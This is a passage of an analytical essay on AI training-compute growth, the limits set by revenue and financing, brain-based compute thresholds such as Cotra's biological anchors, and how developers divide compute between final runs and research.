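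But training runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who trains for too long finishes with outdated chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects leading models to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute would grow only at the 3.3-fold rate of the largest sites unless developers added chips faster.

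Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that investors who can't be sure of a return won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They will build something, see what it earns and then decide on the next step, and each step takes longer than the last. Whitfill and colleagues derived a similar slowdown, starting around 2028, from OpenAI's own spending plans.

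Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a rough outer limit. It estimates that chip supply could support a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, with a very wide range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the central estimate in early 2030.

### Whether revenue can pay for it

Garfinkel expected a slowdown "barring any major changes to the status quo", and the growth of AI revenue may be such a change. Carey set the ceilings by assuming that a company would pay for an experiment out of its research budget, or a government out of taxes. But a company whose models earn money can spend that money on more compute, train better models and earn more.

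So far, AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to keep up with their spending on compute. At current rates of hardware improvement, a company has to increase its spending about threefold every year to quadruple its compute. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, as Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number*.

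Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. That is twice the ceiling Carey set for a company's spending on a single experiment, though Anthropic's figure covers all its compute.

Revenue doesn't yet cover all the costs. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together burn through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training. Investors and lenders have been willing to make up the difference on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the project.

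Most of that money depends on guarantees from larger companies. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, backs $30 billion of the loans, and Google supports the data-centre leases. Lenders supplied only $4.5 billion of the chip financing without Broadcom's backing, and they charged 8.5 percent interest on it, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading companies in the near term.

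The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases and power contracts that will provide capacity only later. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Once it does, they will have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

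Revenue growth also has a limit. You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that if AI companies' revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years. Before then, either revenue growth will slow, slowing the growth in compute spending too, or AI will have changed the economy so much that Carey's ceilings no longer apply.

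## Compute thresholds, and whose compute counts

Growth in compute that can't last may still last long enough. Suppose AGI needs some fixed amount of compute, and the largest training runs will reach that amount before the money runs out. Then it hardly matters how little each doubling has brought so far. Garfinkel sets this out in a note as one way to defend the optimistic reading of OpenAI's data. Whoever makes the argument has to do three things:

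- (a) estimate the least compute that could match the human brain, using evidence unrelated to the current returns on compute;
- (b) show that this much compute will be available before growth stops;
- (c) show that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that can do a large part of what people do.

The estimate of the compute threshold has to be independent of current returns because, by Garfinkel's first premise, faster growth in compute means lower returns, which would raise an estimate based on recent progress. Faster growth doesn't change an estimate based on the brain, so it brings forward the date when compute reaches the threshold.

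Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. He also claimed that OpenAI's data alone should change how soon "near-term AGI" would arrive if it came, but should not make it much more likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that reaching the threshold is enough for AGI, ignore every other route, and suppose the data moves the date for reaching the threshold from ten years away to five. The chance of AGI within five years then rises from zero to 30 percent, while the chance within ten years, or ever, stays at 30 percent. In this example, Garfinkel's claim holds if "near-term" means within ten years, but not if it means within five.

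### Childhoods, Go games and evolution

Carey had already compared the compute trend with three possible thresholds. The simplest is the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age 18. An AI with that much compute should learn what an 18-year-old has learned, provided it also has similar data, similar built-in knowledge and an equally efficient way of learning.

AI systems usually learn more slowly than people, so Carey added a harder milestone based on AlphaGo Zero, which played about 2.5 million games of Go before it became superhuman. At an hour a game, a person playing nonstop would need about 285 years to play that many.

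Both figures depend on how much computation a brain does per second, and the estimates that AI Impacts collected differ enormously. The lowest, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. The median is 10^18, roughly what it takes to simulate the electrical behaviour of 100 billion neurons. Simulating the brain's chemistry as well would take about 10^25.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | A childhood, 18 years (FLOP) | AlphaGo Zero's games, 285 years (FLOP) |
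|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^27 |
| 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | 9.0 × 10^34 |

Carey's last milestone is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of the brain, which is at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP for 10^25 neurons over a billion years. Carey thought this was decades away at best, but guessed that AGI would be easier because human designers supply most of the algorithm that evolution had to find. AGI could come before or after the AlphaGo Zero milestone. General intelligence presumably takes more examples to learn than Go. But AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, needed about a tenth as many examples.

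The median childhood milestone, about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, was about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or just under 12 doublings. That takes 3.4 years at the pace Carey used and almost 24 years at the pace of Moore's law. For anyone who had assumed Moore's law, OpenAI's data therefore brought this milestone forward by about 20 years, far more than in Garfinkel's example. AGI within five, ten or twenty years all became more likely in their view, but never by more than the probability they gave to step (c), that the compute would be enough. If that probability was only 5 percent, the change is small on any definition of "near-term".

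Step (b) also had little margin. Under Carey's price assumptions, a run of that size in 3.4 years would have cost $5 billion to $18 billion, and the top of that range is just under the $20 billion ceiling for a company.

Johncrox thought Carey's threshold was too high. Most of the high estimates measure the compute needed to simulate a physical brain in detail, but the question is how much useful computing the brain does. In *On AI and Compute*, johncrox therefore preferred low estimates, such as Moravec's or the 10^16 FLOP per second estimated by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These come from comparing parts of the brain with software that does a similar job, for example the retina with machine vision. Using the 10^16 estimate, johncrox expected AI projects to pass both the childhood and the AlphaGo Zero milestones within about two years if the trend held. Even if it slowed, johncrox expected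 them to pass the childhood milestone within five years, by March 2024.

That fallback forecast was right. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used more than three times the compute of a human childhood, assuming the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. It wasn't AGI, but johncrox had expected a period when the hardware would be sufficient and researchers would still lack the right algorithms.

### Reaching the median milestone

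Grok 4 came close to the median childhood milestone in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 88 percent of the milestone. Carey's extrapolation had put the milestone at the start of 2022, about three and a half years earlier. The training run also cost much less than Carey's assumptions implied. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, about a fortieth of the $20 billion ceiling, though Carey's costs include preliminary experiments and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't.

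OpenAI has probably passed the milestone since. According to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*, training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations. Step (b) has therefore held for the median estimate, though Garfinkel's doubts about the whole argument could easily have proved justified in this case.

Step (c) is harder to judge. Grok 4 could not do most of the intellectual work people can do, so this much compute is not sufficient on its own. The lowest estimate was already shown to be insufficient in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero had nine times the compute of a Moravec childhood and could play only Go. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its researchers gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

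None of this refutes Carey, whose milestone was conditional on the AI learning as efficiently as a person. Nor does it refute the claim that the compute is *nearly* enough, since a few years of better methods might supply the rest. But AGI arriving soon wouldn't by itself vindicate the threshold argument, because some of the best models seem to have used much less compute than the milestone. Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the milestone. backslashN (2026) discusses this statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, where a reply points out that, given the wording, the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

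### Cotra's biological anchors

The fullest attempt at a threshold forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned at the time that many of the draft's numbers could still change.

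Cotra dropped the assumption that a machine learns as efficiently as a child. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the calculation starts from a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain. If each parameter accounts for about 10 FLOP, the model needs about 10^15 parameters, compared with GPT-3's 10^11. Cotra then used measurements of how neural networks learn to estimate that training it would take H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the "horizon", the number of seconds before the model gets feedback on its performance. It is about one second for playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company.

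Even with a horizon of one second, this is about 175,000 times as much compute as a childhood at the same brain speed. A horizon of one hour multiplies that by 3,600. Cotra took a weighted average over several thresholds, including a human lifetime and the whole of evolution, and combined it with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. The median date was around 2053.

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Her forecast was close on spending and the price of computing. It made a smaller error by ignoring that training runs were getting longer, and a large one on algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic progress to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the later figure was 3.0.

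Cotra based this estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. But later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra said she spent less time on this part than on any other.

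Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would have lowered the threshold for a one-second horizon from 10^30 FLOP in 2020 to about 2 × 10^29 by 2026. The later rate would have lowered it to about 1.4 × 10^27, within reach of the largest training runs. The threshold for a one-hour horizon would still be thousands of times higher.

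John Crox, who wrote the 2019 post as johncrox, put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that the method was sound and one parameter was wrong. That is fair for the inputs, which people have now measured, but nobody has measured the threshold itself. The 2030 date can't confirm the threshold just by matching what people in the field now expect. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also recounts an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who didn't trust the anchors at all and expected researchers to find a new approach first. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened.

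Cotra's forecast was too pessimistic by decades, which counts against Garfinkel's pessimism. But the forecast's largest error was in a quantity that OpenAI's chart didn't measure, so a more optimistic reading of the chart would not have corrected it.

### Four kinds of compute

A threshold argument treats compute as one quantity. Garfinkel's other qualification, that OpenAI's data covers only the best-funded projects and not what a typical researcher has to work with, is a reason to separate at least four:

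| Quantity | Latest estimate | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025; nearly 10^27 in 2026 | about double since July 2025 |
| One company's total compute (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | about fourfold a year |
| World's stock of AI compute | about 16 million H100-equivalents operating, end of 2025 | about 3.3-fold a year |
| Compute per typical researcher | no direct estimate | unknown |

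The company figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which calculates it from the electrical capacity OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If its chips ran for a year at a third of their rated speed, they could complete about 36 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The growth rate for the world's stock comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

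Epoch AI's median compute estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the world's operating stock. That share could be about half if new chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and models for biology and robotics. A country or company can therefore have a lot of AI compute without training any model with close to the record amount of compute.

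There is only limited evidence about how much compute individual researchers use. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A run of the size OpenAI used for its flagship model in 2023 could therefore now be an experiment. Researchers also use compute by giving work to AI agents, which Garfinkel's post doesn't consider. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Both figures describe people with access to the biggest budgets, and university researchers may not have had a comparable increase.

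### Most of the compute goes elsewhere

The largest run has also become a small part of its developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only 9.6 percent of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

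The spending totals are rough because they come from investor documents that include projections for the last quarter. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings disclose their spending. Final runs took 12.3 percent of spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Their share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

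A commenter on johncrox's 2019 post raised a related problem for the childhood milestone. Developers find a good design by trying many, which usually takes more compute than training the one they choose. A child doesn't repeat that search, because evolution already did it. Comparing a single training run with a single childhood leaves out both the developers' search and evolution's.

GPT-5 shows that a developer's best model may not come from its largest training run. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this by the new methods for training reasoning models, which let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of later training could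 match $200 million plus $2 million under the old methods. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had while competitors were catching up.

Developing GPT-5 still probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's research and development spending was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, and it appears to have done so, based on the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra.

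Anthropic's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, also show that a model's capability can differ from what its pretraining loss suggests. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, so it was better at predicting text, but it scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 against 149. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and programming.

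Training compute per model, which OpenAI tracked in 2018, is now a poor guide to how much the best models improve over a year or two. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while OpenAI's total compute grew far more. Models can improve quickly even when the largest training run stays the same size, and a larger run may bring little improvement. A company's total research compute is probably a better guide if finding better methods takes many experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

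Outsiders can hardly track either quantity. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no company has reported the training compute of any of the recent leading models. Researchers have no estimate for half the models in the dataset she uses, and the existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, which is about two years of growth at the trend rate of fivefold a year. OpenAI's 2018 chart aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute, and it included a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.
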